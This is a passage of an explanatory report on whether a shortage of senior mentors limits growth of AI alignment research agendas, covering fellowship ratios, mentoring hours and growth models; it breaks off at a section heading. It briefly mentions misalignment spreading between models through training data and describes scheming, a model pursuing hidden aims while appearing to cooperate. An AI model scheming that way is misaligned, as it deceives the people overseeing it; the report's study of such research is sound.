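# Whether a shortage of senior mentors limits the growth of AI alignment research agendas

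## Alignment agendas, their mentors and what it means for a constraint to bind

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested beforehand. Most of it now concerns large language models. These models learn their behaviour from data rather than following rules a programmer wrote, so even their developers cannot tell from the code what a model will do. Some alignment researchers look for the mechanisms inside neural networks (interpretability). Others build "model organisms", models with a deliberate flaw, to see how misbehaviour arises. Junior researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied what they called subliminal learning, in which a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers and a second model trained on those numbers acquired the preference too. Misalignment spread the same way,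 even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only between models built on the same base.

An agenda is a line of alignment research with its own central question, methods and leading people. One example is the search by the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley, for a mathematically grounded way to explain what neural networks do. Others are Neel Nanda's "pragmatic" interpretability and Abram Demski's work on the conditions under which people can justifiably trust an AI system. Many agendas centre on one or two senior researchers, meaning people who can choose research directions and lead projects without supervision. Newcomers usually learn the work under them, so the number of juniors they can train may decide which agendas grow. Growth may instead depend on money, places and jobs, on the preferences of funders and applicants, or on whether the research problems divide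 into projects a beginner could take on.

### How people enter

Many newcomers start with a short course. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, used to send incoming participants through one called Alignment 201. In a retrospective on the winter 2023–24 cohort, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues explained that MATS dropped the course because it was designed for remote students with mixed backgrounds, moderate time and little facilitation, whereas MATS participants had different needs. Those same features make a course easy to repeat for thousands of people. Such courses teach newcomers the vocabulary and give them an overview of the field, but they don't provide an experienced critic's feedback on a research project.

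In a mentored fellowship, junior researchers, called fellows, work on projects under a mentor. A mentor here means any researcher who supervises juniors' projects, whether in a fellowship, a laboratory team or a university group. MATS, one such fellowship, counts 631 alumni. Its winter 2027 round runs for twelve weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London, with a possible extension of six to twelve months. MATS sorts applicants first into broad tracks and then into streams. A stream is one mentor, or several who share fellows, together with their fellows. Each stream has its own agenda, and MATS compares choosing among streams to applying to PhD supervisors.

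The other programmes differ in format. SPAR is a three-month, part-time, remote programme, and its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects. The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and has taken more than 200 people since early 2025. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* is full-time and runs from September 2026 to February 2027, nearly the same dates as a pilot fellowship at OpenAI. At LASR Labs in London, teams of three or four spend thirteen weeks producing a paper under one supervisor.

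Doctoral groups and laboratory teams are the slower routes. A doctoral student has the same supervisor for years. A junior employee on a laboratory team has colleagues nearby, but has to get hired first, and the companies fill many safety posts internally. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, which found that frontier AI companies separate safety research from the engineering that puts safeguards into products, and staff the engineering largely with people who already know their systems. Outsiders are more likely to get hired on the research side, often through a fellowship. Over 35% of past Anthropic fellows went on to work at the company.

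Not every mentor is senior. SPAR typically looks for mentors with the experience of a late-stage PhD student or a former MATS fellow, and asks the more junior ones to keep their projects close to their existing research. Such a mentor can supervise a well-defined project but still be years from setting a direction that others would follow. A count of mentors therefore overstates how many people could lead an agenda.

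### What a mentor does

The mentor's influence begins with the choice of project. In the Anthropic stream at MATS, researchers pitch ideas, fellows try some out for about a week and then state their preferences, and whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor. A cybersecurity stream in the same programme assigns the direction and leaves fellows the tactics. Rocket and colleagues found that mentors most often "shaped" a project, somewhere between dictating it and leaving it open. The choice can take up much of a short programme. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, a fellow's account of the January to March 2026 cohort, describes spending about five of the twelve weeks exploring with the mentors Alex Turner and Alex Cloud before settling on a project, which the fellow thought unusual.

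After that, the fellow runs experiments each week and presents the results. The mentor judges which results are meaningful, and together they plan the next week. Turner and Cloud's team met on Thursdays, and the fellow's whole week revolved around that meeting. More than once, the fellow learned there that a full day's work had been "doomed from the start". A mentor who catches a mistake at the weekly meeting saves the fellow from building on it for another month and shows how an experienced researcher spots that kind of mistake.

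Much of the rest of supervision does not need a researcher of that calibre. Many programmes employ research managers, who handle planning, progress checks and obstacles so that the mentor can concentrate on research advice. Astra fellows meet with one every week, separately from their mentor. In *What I like about MATS and research management*, a MATS staff member writes that mentor and fellow talk only about research, while the manager helps with everything else, including conflicts with colleagues, career plans and sleep.

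Finally, the mentor vouches for the fellow. Teichman's interviewees gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a strong recommendation from a colleague they trusted, than to credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors praise all their students so highly. The study relies on impressions rather than measurements, and MATS, which promotes itself on its mentorship, has an interest in the result. But the fellow of early 2026 reached the same view as a candidate, and advised newcomers with thin CVs not to look for jobs during the programme, because the mentor's reference would help them more than the applications. MATS also uses mentors' recommendations itself, basing admission to its extension on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the fellow's written and presented work (MATS, 2026). A new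 mentor can supervise as carefully as an established one and still be less able to help fellows get jobs, because employers do not yet know how to interpret that mentor's praise.

### Why research taste is thought to need a mentor

Research taste is skill at judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Rocket and colleagues include judging which hypotheses to consider, how to measure progress, and when to abandon a line of work. Teichman calls it perhaps the most essential skill and the most elusive. LASR Labs gives its participants a week to practise on a handful of candidate projects, but warns that learning to recognise promising projects often takes many years.

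Learning to choose good research questions is slow because the feedback comes late. A bug in the code shows up in minutes and a badly designed experiment in days, but a poor research question can look fine for months. Someone working alone might learn from a few poor questions a year. A mentor who has already watched similar projects fail can judge a question before the work starts and explain the judgment.

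A stronger claim is that part of this judgement cannot be learned from reading at all. Sociologists of science call such knowledge tacit, which Collins (2001) defines as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but not, or not so far, by other means. The classic study, *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), followed the spread of a new gas laser from the Canadian defence laboratory that announced it in 1970 to seven laboratories in Britain. There were many papers on the laser, but nobody Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories learned by visiting, by telephoning, or by taking on someone from a place that had succeeded. Even the successful builders did not know everything that made their lasers work. One visitor noticed, only because of earlier experience, that another group's laser depended on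 a property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant.

The same study gives an early description of a mentoring bottleneck. One British government laboratory taught most of the others, and it became harder to reach as enquiries increased. One of the laser's inventors reported that requests for talks and conference appearances had halted development for a year. Collins attributed the queue to competition as well as scarce knowledge. The universities could have learned from one another, but competition made them guarded, so fewer people were willing to teach than had the knowledge to do so.

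It is uncertain how far the laser case applies to alignment. A laser either works or it doesn't, so teacher and learner can both tell when the learner has acquired the skill, but there is no equally clear test for research taste. Personal contact also transmits mistakes. One source laboratory gave the impression that a set of electrodes needed very precise machining, which defeated one group of learners, while an American team used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success. Some personal contact may also be replaceable. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, proposes in *Research Taste Exercises* that learners write down a list of research ideas and have a mentor rate each one. This feedback is worse than the feedback from carrying out an idea, but learners can get orders of magnitude more of it. The exercise still needs a mentor, but it takes minutes of the mentor's time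 rather than the months a project would need.

### When a constraint binds

If juniors need mentors, an agenda's growth depends partly on its mentoring capacity: the number of juniors its mentors can supervise at once at an acceptable quality. (How large that number is in practice, and how many hours stand behind it, is a matter of measurement.) It also depends on other things, and a simple formula puts them side by side. Let *M* be mentoring capacity, *P* the number of funded places, *A* the number of suitable applicants, and *J* the number of jobs that will be open to the agenda's trainees afterwards. Then the number of juniors the agenda can take and keep is

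intake = min(*M*, *P*, *A*, *J*).

The binding constraint is the limit that would raise growth if it were loosened and the others stayed the same. Suppose an agenda has two mentors who can each supervise four juniors, money for 20 places, 60 suitable applicants and 10 later jobs. It takes only eight people because its mentors can supervise no more, so funding for more than eight places has no effect.

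| Situation | *M* | *P* | *A* | *J* | Intake | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two mentors | 8 | 20 | 60 | 10 | 8 | Mentoring capacity |
| Ten more funded places | 8 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 8 | Mentoring capacity |
| A third mentor | 12 | 20 | 60 | 10 | 10 | Jobs |
| A fourth mentor | 16 | 20 | 60 | 10 | 10 | Jobs |
| A third mentor and five more jobs | 12 | 20 | 60 | 15 | 12 | Mentoring capacity |

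The third mentor could supervise four people but adds only two to the intake, because there are only ten jobs. The fourth mentor adds nobody. So mentors can be an agenda's bottleneck today but not after it hires one more. Mentors and jobs can also limit the intake at the same time. If there were eight jobs instead of ten, raising the intake would take both a new mentor and a new job.

The 60 applicants for eight spots are weak evidence about which constraint binds. They show that the agenda isn't short of applicants, but just as many people would apply if it had plenty of mentors and only enough money for eight spots. To identify the binding constraint, we need to see what happens when someone loosens one of the constraints, or at least know which resource is going unused.

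The formula simplifies how real programmes work. A shortage of jobs limits intake only after a delay, so a fellowship can spend years training people whom nobody will hire. The four quantities also affect one another. Rocket and colleagues note that MATS's funding depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about its mentors, so a well-regarded mentor can raise *P* as well as *M*. Scarce supervision can lower *A*, because organisations with no time to train people consider only those who are nearly independent suitable, a point Teichman heard repeatedly. *M* also depends on what counts as "acceptable quality", so a mentor with eight juniors might take on a ninth by giving each of them slightly less supervision.

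The winter 2023–24 retrospective names mentor time as the limiting constraint, but it also reports that MATS lacked the money to admit as many fellows as its mentors wanted. On the definition used here, funded places were therefore the binding constraint that winter, at least for mentors who had room left. More money would have raised the intake up to the mentors' own caps, and only then would mentor time have limited it.

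### The field, the agenda and the difference between agendas

Arguments about mentor shortages often fail to distinguish what limits the whole field, what limits a single agenda, and why one agenda grows more than another. Evidence about one of these questions can be badly misleading about the others.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an overview from spring 2026, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people across the field to finish technical research fellowships that year. It reports that many fellowships take fewer people than they have capacity for, and that senior researchers who could mentor juniors are hard to find. Unfilled places can coexist with a shortage of mentors because mentors are not interchangeable. Someone with good judgement about interpretability experiments cannot simply take over supervising a fellow who wants to prove theorems about trust.

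In a hypothetical field of two agendas, both with ample money and jobs, the larger can mentor 26 juniors and has 10 suitable applicants, while the smaller can mentor 4 and has 15. Together they have 30 mentoring slots for 25 applicants, a surplus of 5. But the larger agenda takes 10 people and the smaller takes 4, for a total of 14, so 11 suitable applicants go without a mentor while 16 slots stay empty. In general, the agendas' combined intake can never exceed the result of applying the formula to the field's totals, and it falls below that result whenever some agendas have spare mentoring slots while others have spare applicants. The balance between slots and applicants varies a good deal across real streams. In winter 2023–24, individual MATS mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants.

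A mentor shortage that two agendas share equally cannot explain why one outgrows the other. If two agendas each start with capacity for eight juniors and are short of mentors every year for a decade, but one ends up three times the size of the other, explaining the gap requires finding out why the larger one kept getting mentors and the other did not. Its retention may have been higher, meaning that a larger share of its trainees stayed and became mentors. Its time to independence, the years a newcomer needs before leading projects and mentoring others, may have been shorter. A funder may have paid for two senior hires. Or the cause may lie in its problem structure, if its central problem split into separate projects with quick feedback, so that each trainee had something to lead.

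## How many juniors each mentor takes, and for how many hours

Nobody measures mentoring capacity directly, but fellowships publish how many fellows and mentors take part in a round. MATS had 63 fellows in winter 2023–24. It gave the number of mentors as 20 in one place and 23 in another, which works out to 3.2 or 2.7 fellows per mentor. That ratio has fallen since. In summer 2024 MATS had about 90 fellows and 40 mentors (2.3 fellows per mentor). According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, that summer's round had 98 fellows and 57 mentors (1.7). For summer 2026 MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors (1.2).

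In two and a half years, the number of MATS fellows roughly doubled, while the number of mentors grew at least fourfold. MATS took 120 fellows, but its 100 mentors would have had room for 300 if each could still supervise three. These figures would count against a mentor shortage if mentors did the same job in 2026 as in 2023, but many don't.

Other fellowships publish less data. LASR Labs assigns one supervisor to each team, which determines its ratio. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, planned for about 25 fellows in its summer 2026 round but does not give the number of mentors. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists 45 mentors, 11 for empirical research and 34 for strategy and governance, but does not give the number of fellows. SPAR reports how many projects it has, and Anthropic reports the total number of fellows it has taken since its programme began.

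| Programme | Round | Mentors | Fellows | Fellows per mentor | Length | Contact with mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Winter 2023–24 | 20 or 23 | 63 | 3.2 or 2.7 | 10 weeks | Median 2.0 hours a week, mean 3.0 |
| MATS | Summer 2024 | 40 | About 90 | 2.3 | 10 weeks | Not given |
| MATS | Winter 2024–25 | Not given | About 80 planned | Not given | 10 weeks | At least 1 hour a week |
| MATS | Summer 2025 | 57 | 98 | 1.7 | 10 weeks | At least 1 hour a week |
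| MATS | Summer 2026 | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 12 weeks | At least 1 hour a week |
| SPAR | Spring 2026 | Not given (130+ projects) | Not given | Mentor decides | 3 months | Mentor gives 2–10 hours a week in total |
| Anthropic Fellows | Since early 2025 | Not given | Over 200 in all | Not given | 4 months | Not given |
| LASR Labs | Winter 2027 | 1 per team | 3–4 per team | 3–4 | 13 weeks | Not given |
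| Constellation's Astra | 2026 | 45 listed | Not given | Not given | 5 months | Weekly meeting |
| Pivotal | Summer 2026 | Not given | About 25 | Not given | 9 weeks | Weekly one-to-one |

### Mentors who share fellows

Dividing the number of fellows by the number of mentors treats each fellow as having only one mentor, which was never quite true at MATS. A group at New York University already advertised itself to applicants as a mentorship team in winter 2023–24, and by summer 2026 it had become much more common for mentors to share fellows.

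Counting mentors gives equal weight to different amounts of mentoring, most clearly in what MATS called the megastream, a coalition of mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and other organisations. Dozens of researchers pitched projects to its fellows, and some projects had co-mentors as well as a primary mentor. Some co-mentors were as involved as the primary mentor, while others attended meetings only as needed. Each of these occasional co-mentors counts as one mentor, as does Neel Nanda, who has a stream of eight.

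A small formula shows how much this matters. Let *F* be the number of fellows, *M* the number of mentors and *k* the average number of mentors per fellow. The average mentor then has

*kF* / *M*

fellows to keep up with. In summer 2026 that was 1.2*k*. If every fellow had a single mentor, the answer is 1.2. If the typical fellow had two, it is 2.4, and at about 2.6 mentors per fellow the average mentor would have had as many fellows as in winter 2023–24, on the higher of the two estimates for that round. MATS does not publish *k*. Even if it did, the formula would overstate the burden on co-mentors, because it counts an occasional visitor to a project as a full supervisor.

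Counting streams avoids part of the problem, because a stream is one unit however many mentors share it. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares streams' rankings of summer 2026 applicants with a central score. It covers the 25 streams that ranked at least five applicants and leaves out Nanda's, so there were at least 26 streams. If each took at least one fellow, the average stream had at most 4.6 fellows (120 fellows / 26 streams).

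The true average per stream is lower, because the analysis leaves out streams that ranked fewer than five applicants. It would be below the 2.7 to 3.2 fellows per mentor of winter 2023–24 only if there were more than about 40 streams in all, which is quite possible with 100 mentors. The published counts therefore do not establish whether the number of fellows each stream supervises has fallen.

Nineteen of the 25 streams are named after one person, and one is named after two. The other five belong to groups: the Alignment Research Center, Team Shard, the red team at the UK AI Security Institute, the Safe AI Forum and the megastream. Adding Nanda makes 22 named people. The remaining 78 or so mentors must have been in the five groups, in streams too small for the analysis, or helping in a stream named after someone else.

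At least six streams in MATS's autumn 2026 round also had more than one mentor. One of these streams is on scheming, where a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Its fellows work with two mentors, but may spend more time with one than the other depending on the project.

Fellows also share projects. A Google DeepMind mentor at MATS expected fellows to work in teams of two or three, with one main mentor per project and possibly a co-mentor from the same company. At LASR Labs, the whole team writes one paper, so a supervisor has four people but only one research question to think about. A MATS mentor with the same number of fellows may have four questions, and has to follow the literature, code and results for each project separately.

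### How unevenly mentors take fellows

The number of fellows per mentor varies widely within a round. Nanda had ten fellows in winter 2023–24, nearly a sixth of the cohort. Without him and his fellows, that winter's average drops from 3.2 fellows per mentor to 2.8, or from 2.7 to 2.4 using the higher count of mentors.

An average per mentor also understates how crowded a typical fellow's stream is, because a large stream has more fellows in it to experience the crowding. Take the count of 20 mentors. Suppose that the 53 fellows who weren't with Nanda were spread as evenly as possible over the other 19 mentors, at 2.8 each. The average fellow's mentor then had

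(10 × 10 + 53 × 2.8) / 63 = 3.9

fellows, compared with 3.2 fellows for the average mentor. Any less even spread would make the gap wider. For a question about how much attention juniors get, the fellow's average is the more useful one.

MATS has published this kind of figure for two later rounds, counting mentors who share fellows as one. The median fellow shared a mentor with one other fellow in summer 2024 and with two others in winter 2024–25. More mentors also had three to five fellows in the winter round. The winter figures were provisional, because some co-mentors had not yet divided their fellows between them. Still, the median fellow's group grew from two to three during a period when the number of fellows per mentor was falling from one summer to the next. This is consistent with MATS adding co-mentors as well as new streams, though it doesn't prove it.

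Nanda's stream also shows that the number of juniors per mentor depends on when one counts. In winter 2023–24 he accepted 30 people into a five-week training phase. They attended lectures and watched him do research, then spent the last two weeks on a research sprint in pairs. He took ten of them on to the main programme, chosen mainly on their sprint work. For summer 2026, MATS (2025) planned for about 32 people in a five-week online phase and about eight in the twelve weeks that followed, so he would have about 32 juniors in February and eight in June. He can take more people in the first phase because most of what he offers then, such as a lecture, takes the same time for 30 people as for three.

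### Hours of contact

The best figures on hours come from the fellows of winter 2023–24, who reported how long their mentors spent communicating with them each week. The median was 2.0 hours and the mean 3.0, so a minority of fellows must have received much more time than the rest. Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week and adds up to 20 hours over the ten weeks.

These are the fellows' estimates, and adding them up doesn't give the time mentors spent. At a mean of 3.0 hours, 63 fellows had a total of 189 hours of contact a week. Divided among 20 mentors, that is 9.5 hours each, and among 23 it is 8.2. But the total counts an hour-long meeting with three fellows as three hours, when the mentor spent only one. It also leaves out time a mentor spends alone reading a draft or thinking about an odd result.

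Two streams from summer 2026 show that a mentor can spend far fewer hours than their fellows receive in total. Abram Demski's default at MATS was an hour alone with each fellow every week, plus a two-hour group meeting. Each fellow therefore gets three hours a week, and Demski spends *n* + 2 hours on *n* fellows. With four fellows, he would spend six hours and they would receive twelve in total. Each extra fellow adds at least an hour to his week. Arthur Conmy, whose stream tests interpretability techniques, scheduled one hour a week in group meetings and added other calls when fellows needed them. If all his fellows attend the same meeting, an extra fellow doesn't add to his scheduled time.

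The minimum is usually one hour of mentor time a week. MATS told applicants for winter 2024–25 to expect at least that much, with more contact over Slack, and has kept the same minimum since. This promised minimum is not comparable with the two hours reported for winter 2023–24, which was a median. In an earlier description of the programme, MATS staff said that mentors often had only about one to two hours a week to talk with fellows about the technical side of their research. It is unclear whether that was for each fellow or for all of a mentor's fellows together. If it was for all of them, a mentor with three fellows would have 20 to 40 minutes a week for each.

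Some streams offer much more than the minimum. At the Alignment Research Center, MATS fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and two to three hours is not uncommon. They also spend about a quarter of their time, or about ten hours of a full-time week, working with or learning from the centre's other researchers. A count of fellows per official mentor would miss nearly all of that time with other researchers. By contrast, a fellow in a stream on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, gets a one-hour meeting each week and can expect an answer to a written question within two days.

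According to SPAR, its mentors choose to give between 2 and 10 hours a week in total and can take as many mentees as they like. Mentees work between 5 and 20 hours a week. If a mentor spends four hours a week meeting four mentees separately, and each mentee works ten hours, each gets one hour of supervision. That is half the MATS median, but it is one hour for every ten hours of work, compared with one for every twenty for the median MATS fellow. A part-time programme can therefore offer less weekly contact and still supervise the work closely. But a SPAR mentor who gives the minimum two hours to a team of eight would have 15 minutes for each person.

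The length of the programme also affects how much a mentor can teach. Weekly meetings would total nine at Pivotal, twelve in MATS's summer 2026 round and more than twenty over Astra's five months. A fellow who chooses a poor question in week three therefore has more time at Astra to see the consequences and try another.

### Fellows who stay on

Counts for a single round leave out fellows from earlier rounds who are still working with the same mentor. MATS (2026) reports that about 75% of fellows continue into the extension, and estimates that this phase makes up around 60% of the time fellows spend in the programme. A ratio based only on new fellows therefore leaves out more than half of the time for which fellows need supervision.

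A mentor who takes two fellows in June and two more the following January will have four in January if both summer fellows stay on, but the figures count only two. The summer programme ends in late August, and a six-month extension starting two weeks later runs into March. Fellows in the extension work more independently and see their mentors less often, but they still need some attention, and they are writing up papers that the mentor will probably want to read closely.

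Pivotal similarly offers up to six months of extra funding and mentorship. It accepted about 90% of extension applications in the round before summer 2026.

Anthropic's total needs the opposite correction. The 200 or more fellows it has taken were never there all at once. The pilot was small: Anthropic planned for 10 to 15 fellows working full-time for six months from March 2025. If 200 people came for the current four months each over about 18 months, the average number present at any one time was

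200 × 4 / 18 ≈ 44.

That average is three or four times the size of the pilot. It covers a period of growth, so recent cohorts were probably larger. The number of fellows each Anthropic researcher takes is unknown, and a company with many researchers could supervise 44 people with each researcher taking only one.

### Laboratory teams and university groups

Fellowships account for only part of the mentoring in the field, and the rest is much harder to count. There appears to be no public figure for how many people report to each manager on the alignment teams at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Dividing a team's size by its number of managers would not give the number of juniors per mentor, because a junior employee often learns from a colleague on the same project who isn't their manager.

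University groups usually list their members, but the lists don't show who supervises whom from week to week. Roger Grosse at Toronto, He He at New York University and Peter Henderson at Princeton all had MATS streams in summer 2026, but none has a published figure for hours per doctoral student. Professors supervise MATS fellows in addition to the students already in their groups, so the MATS ratio understates how many juniors they supervise.

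One university group in MATS's autumn round did describe how it divides the mentoring. Its stream is on modelling pandemic responses, which is outside alignment, but the arrangement is common in universities. The head of the group meets the fellow for 30 to 60 minutes a week. Although the fellow formally has one mentor, a postdoctoral researcher or doctoral student, or perhaps both, also works closely with the fellow and gives feedback about once a week.

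Some mentors also work in more than one programme. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI and Gabriel Kulp of RAND, a research institute, both had streams in MATS's summer 2026 round, and Constellation lists both as Astra mentors. It also lists Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who pitched projects in the megastream. Adding up the mentors in each programme therefore overstates how many mentors there are. Each programme's ratio of fellows to mentors can also understate a mentor's load, because someone with two fellows in each of two programmes has four in total, but each programme's figures include only two.

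Agendas can also depend heavily on a few organisations. Of Astra's 11 empirical mentors, five work at Redwood Research and two at Truthful AI, a research group led by Owain Evans. An applicant who wants to work on something else has only four mentors to choose from.

### Seniority, quality and unused room

The published counts mix senior mentors with newer ones. In winter 2023–24, 16 of the 23 MATS mentors were new to the program. Some of them were experienced researchers who hadn't mentored there before, but the count doesn't distinguish them from first-time supervisors. Astra's list also mixes the two. For example, Aryan Bhatt, one of its mentors, was an Astra fellow under Shlegeris and now runs a team at Redwood.

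A low ratio doesn't guarantee good supervision either. In a MATS survey of alumni, the mentors who provided less value were generally those with very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience. The only fellow of a busy new mentor could easily learn less than one of eight under Nanda, who has worked with about 60 MATS fellows. Fellows may even benefit from having more peers in their stream. In the same survey, 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said this of their peers. The survey doesn't show when a stream becomes too large, and the limit must be different for a mentor who runs one group meeting than for one who meets each fellow individually.

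For winter 2024–25, MATS set each mentor's number of fellows using ratings and recommendations from outside advisers and, for returning mentors, also ratings from former fellows and MATS research managers. A large stream is therefore partly a sign that other people think well of the mentor. Comparing results across streams could hide harm from crowding, since the best mentors may have the most fellows and do well in spite of it.

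Finally, the ratio measures how many fellows a mentor took, which can be well below how many they could have taken. A shortage of places, applicants or jobs may have limited intake before mentoring capacity did. Funding limited intake for some MATS mentors in winter 2023–24, and for the following winter prospective mentors asked for 223 fellows in a round with about 80 places. SPAR has no such cap on the number of mentees, but it tells mentors that they need not take anyone if no applicant is a good match.

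## The case that senior mentors set the limit

Many people who hire alignment researchers say they have the money for more staff but not enough senior researchers to supervise them. The fullest account of this view comes from interviews John Teichman did for MATS in late 2025. He concluded that each senior researcher can supervise only a limited number of juniors "before quality degrades", and that an organisation that grows too fast risks overwhelming its seniors. Organisations therefore turn away juniors they would have to train, and look for people who can already set a direction and work alone.

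If this is right, the shortage perpetuates itself. Current mentors have no time to closely supervise a junior who needs two years of it, so a few years later the field has one fewer mentor than it could have had. An individual employer has little reason to provide that supervision, since the junior might leave for a competitor once trained.

Employers' hiring preferences may worsen the shortage. Technical organisations told Teichman that they mostly needed people who could quickly run experiments within an existing agenda, but Teichman suspects that the field would gain more from people who can start new ones. Some interviewees complained that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but would produce less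 research. Longer fellowships or four-week trials would help employers find people who need little supervision, but would not train more of them.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, described the same problem in a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Kidd said that once an organisation reaches a certain size, the main question about a candidate is whether they are good enough to justify the extra management and could soon manage others. Kidd believed that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 people reporting to them, and that some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20.

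Those numbers, which Kidd gave from memory, fit a shortage of managers. But Kidd also said that the Anthropic team was tripling in size every year, which is hard to reconcile with a firm limit of a few juniors per senior researcher. The two claims are compatible if most of the 18 needed very little research supervision, perhaps because Anthropic had hired them for that reason.

Teichman's findings are impressions, and the report doesn't give the number of interviewees, out of 23, who named mentors as their main shortage. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. The interviewees were typically founders or people leading teams and programmes, who know what their own organisations lack but are poorly placed to compare it with what the rest of the field lacks. Some larger organisations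 were a clear exception to the mentor shortage, because they had room to supervise more people but couldn't hire them under internal limits on headcount.

The spring 2026 overview of the field's talent constraints adds little independent evidence. Its view of senior researchers relies on Teichman's interviews, and by its own account, most of the overview depends heavily on material from MATS.

### What another fellow costs

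Rocket and colleagues surveyed MATS mentors from winter 2023–24 about what they would give up by taking one more fellow, and 95% said the time would come from their own projects. The round had only 23 mentors, so 95% must mean all but one of those who answered.

The survey also asked what mentors would have done that winter without MATS. For 74%, mentoring had taken time from the projects they worked on outside the programme. MATS cited this figure to justify its high bar for admission, and said it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. If a mentor's own research is valuable, a fellow has to produce a good deal to justify the mentor's time.

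Fellows can make up for some of that time by working on the mentor's agenda. Many mentors hoped for this, but far fewer reported that it happened. MATS attributed the gap to first-time mentors expecting more than fellows could do in ten weeks. An agenda's leaders may therefore slow their own work for a while to train people, and they get the time back only if some of those people keep working on the agenda.

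### The search for governance mentors

MATS had money but ran short of mentors in AI governance, which covers the laws, policies and institutions around AI. In winter 2022–23 it supported Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, but neither took fellows beyond the initial training phase. For summer 2023 it approached seven researchers, and only one was interested. It tried again for the following winter, with little success. Before the summer 2024 round it wrote to 25 people, asked them to tell their colleagues, and heard from seven more interested researchers. Shortly before that round started, four governance mentors had joined.

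By then, MATS had enough money for its summer plans and intended to expand its governance work if more good mentors came forward, so the number of good mentors set the limit on that work.

But governance mentors may not have been scarce in the field as a whole. MATS thought that other fellowships were already making good use of the people who could supervise governance research, and that some researchers may have avoided a programme with "alignment" in its name and close ties to Berkeley. Two years later, Constellation's Astra fellowship listed 34 mentors for strategy and governance. Some must have gained their experience in the meantime, while others could probably have supervised someone in 2024 but didn't want to do it at MATS.

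Governance may also be unusually hard to learn without a mentor. Teichman's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works and that much of this knowledge is tacit. People learn it through internships and mentorships in government, where most alignment researchers have never worked.

### How an agenda grows by training its own mentors

The mentor view is partly a claim about time, because today's trainees are tomorrow's mentors. A simple model makes the claim precise. Suppose that an agenda gets all its new mentors by training them. Let *M*(*t*) be the number of mentors in year *t*, and let each mentor train *c* juniors a year. Retention is *p*, so that share of the juniors become mentors, *T* years after their year of training, and a share *d* of the existing mentors leave every year. Then

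*M*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *d*) *M*(*t*) + *p* *c* *M*(*t* − *T*).

The first term is the number of mentors who stay. The second is the number of new mentors, which depends on how many mentors the agenda had *T* years earlier, when the new mentors were juniors.

To find the long-run growth rate, suppose that the number of mentors is multiplied by the same factor *g* every year. Then *M*(*t* + 1) is *g* times *M*(*t*), and *M*(*t* − *T*) is *M*(*t*) divided by *g* to the power *T*. Dividing the whole equation by *M*(*t*) gives

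*g* = 1 − *d* + *p* *c* / *g*^*T*.

If the agenda stays the same size, *g* is 1 and the equation reduces to *pc* = *d*, so new mentors exactly replace those who leave. If *pc* is larger than *d*, the right side is larger than the left when *g* is 1. Increasing *g* raises the left side and lowers the right, so they become equal at some value above 1. The agenda therefore grows only if

*pc* > *d*.

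This condition does not depend on the time to independence, so slow training delays growth but can't make a growing agenda shrink.

Nobody has published *p* or *T* for an alignment agenda, so any inputs are illustrative. This example uses *c* = 4, for a mentor with two new fellows in each of two rounds a year, and *p* = 0.1, *T* = 3 and *d* = 0.1. The value of *p* is low because it counts only people who stay with the agenda and go on to supervise others. The value of *d* is close to a figure for science in general. *Consistent churn of early career researchers* (Boothby, Milojević and colleagues, 2022) used the publication records of 3.5 million researchers in the United States and found that about 11% published their last paper in any given year.

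That 11% is too high for senior academics, because researchers leave most often in their first few years. It could still be too low for alignment mentors, who can abandon an agenda without leaving research.

With these inputs, *pc* is 0.4, four times *d*, and the number of mentors grows by about 16% a year, doubling in a little under five years. If retention is 2% instead of 10%, *pc* is only 0.08 and the agenda shrinks by about 1.6% a year, even though every mentor still trains four people a year. The break-even retention is *d*/*c*, or 2.5%.

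| Case | *c* | *p* | *T* | *d* | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 4 | 10% | 3 years | 10% | 16% | 4.7 years |
| Twice as many juniors per mentor | 8 | 10% | 3 years | 10% | 28% | 2.8 years |
| Twice as many juniors, half the retention | 8 | 5% | 3 years | 10% | 16% | 4.7 years |
| Faster independence | 4 | 10% | 1 year | 10% | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Slower independence | 4 | 10% | 6 years | 10% | 11% | 6.5 years |
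| More mentors leave | 4 | 10% | 3 years | 20% | 10% | 7.3 years |
| Very low retention | 4 | 2% | 3 years | 10% | −1.6% | Never |

Doubling the number of juniors helps only if retention holds up, and there is some reason to doubt that it would. In *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022) linked records of who mentored whom in academia to the mentees' later publications. Mentees from large groups generally did better than those from small groups if they stayed in academia, but they were significantly less likely to stay. Mentees of more productive mentors were also more likely to leave. Larger groups may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that adding a student causes another to leave, and leaving academia is not the same as leaving an alignment agenda. But a programme that counts only how many fellows each mentor trains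 could miss a fall in retention that cancels the gain.

A research project with quick feedback may need less of a mentor's time and make people independent sooner.

### Why a young agenda is fragile
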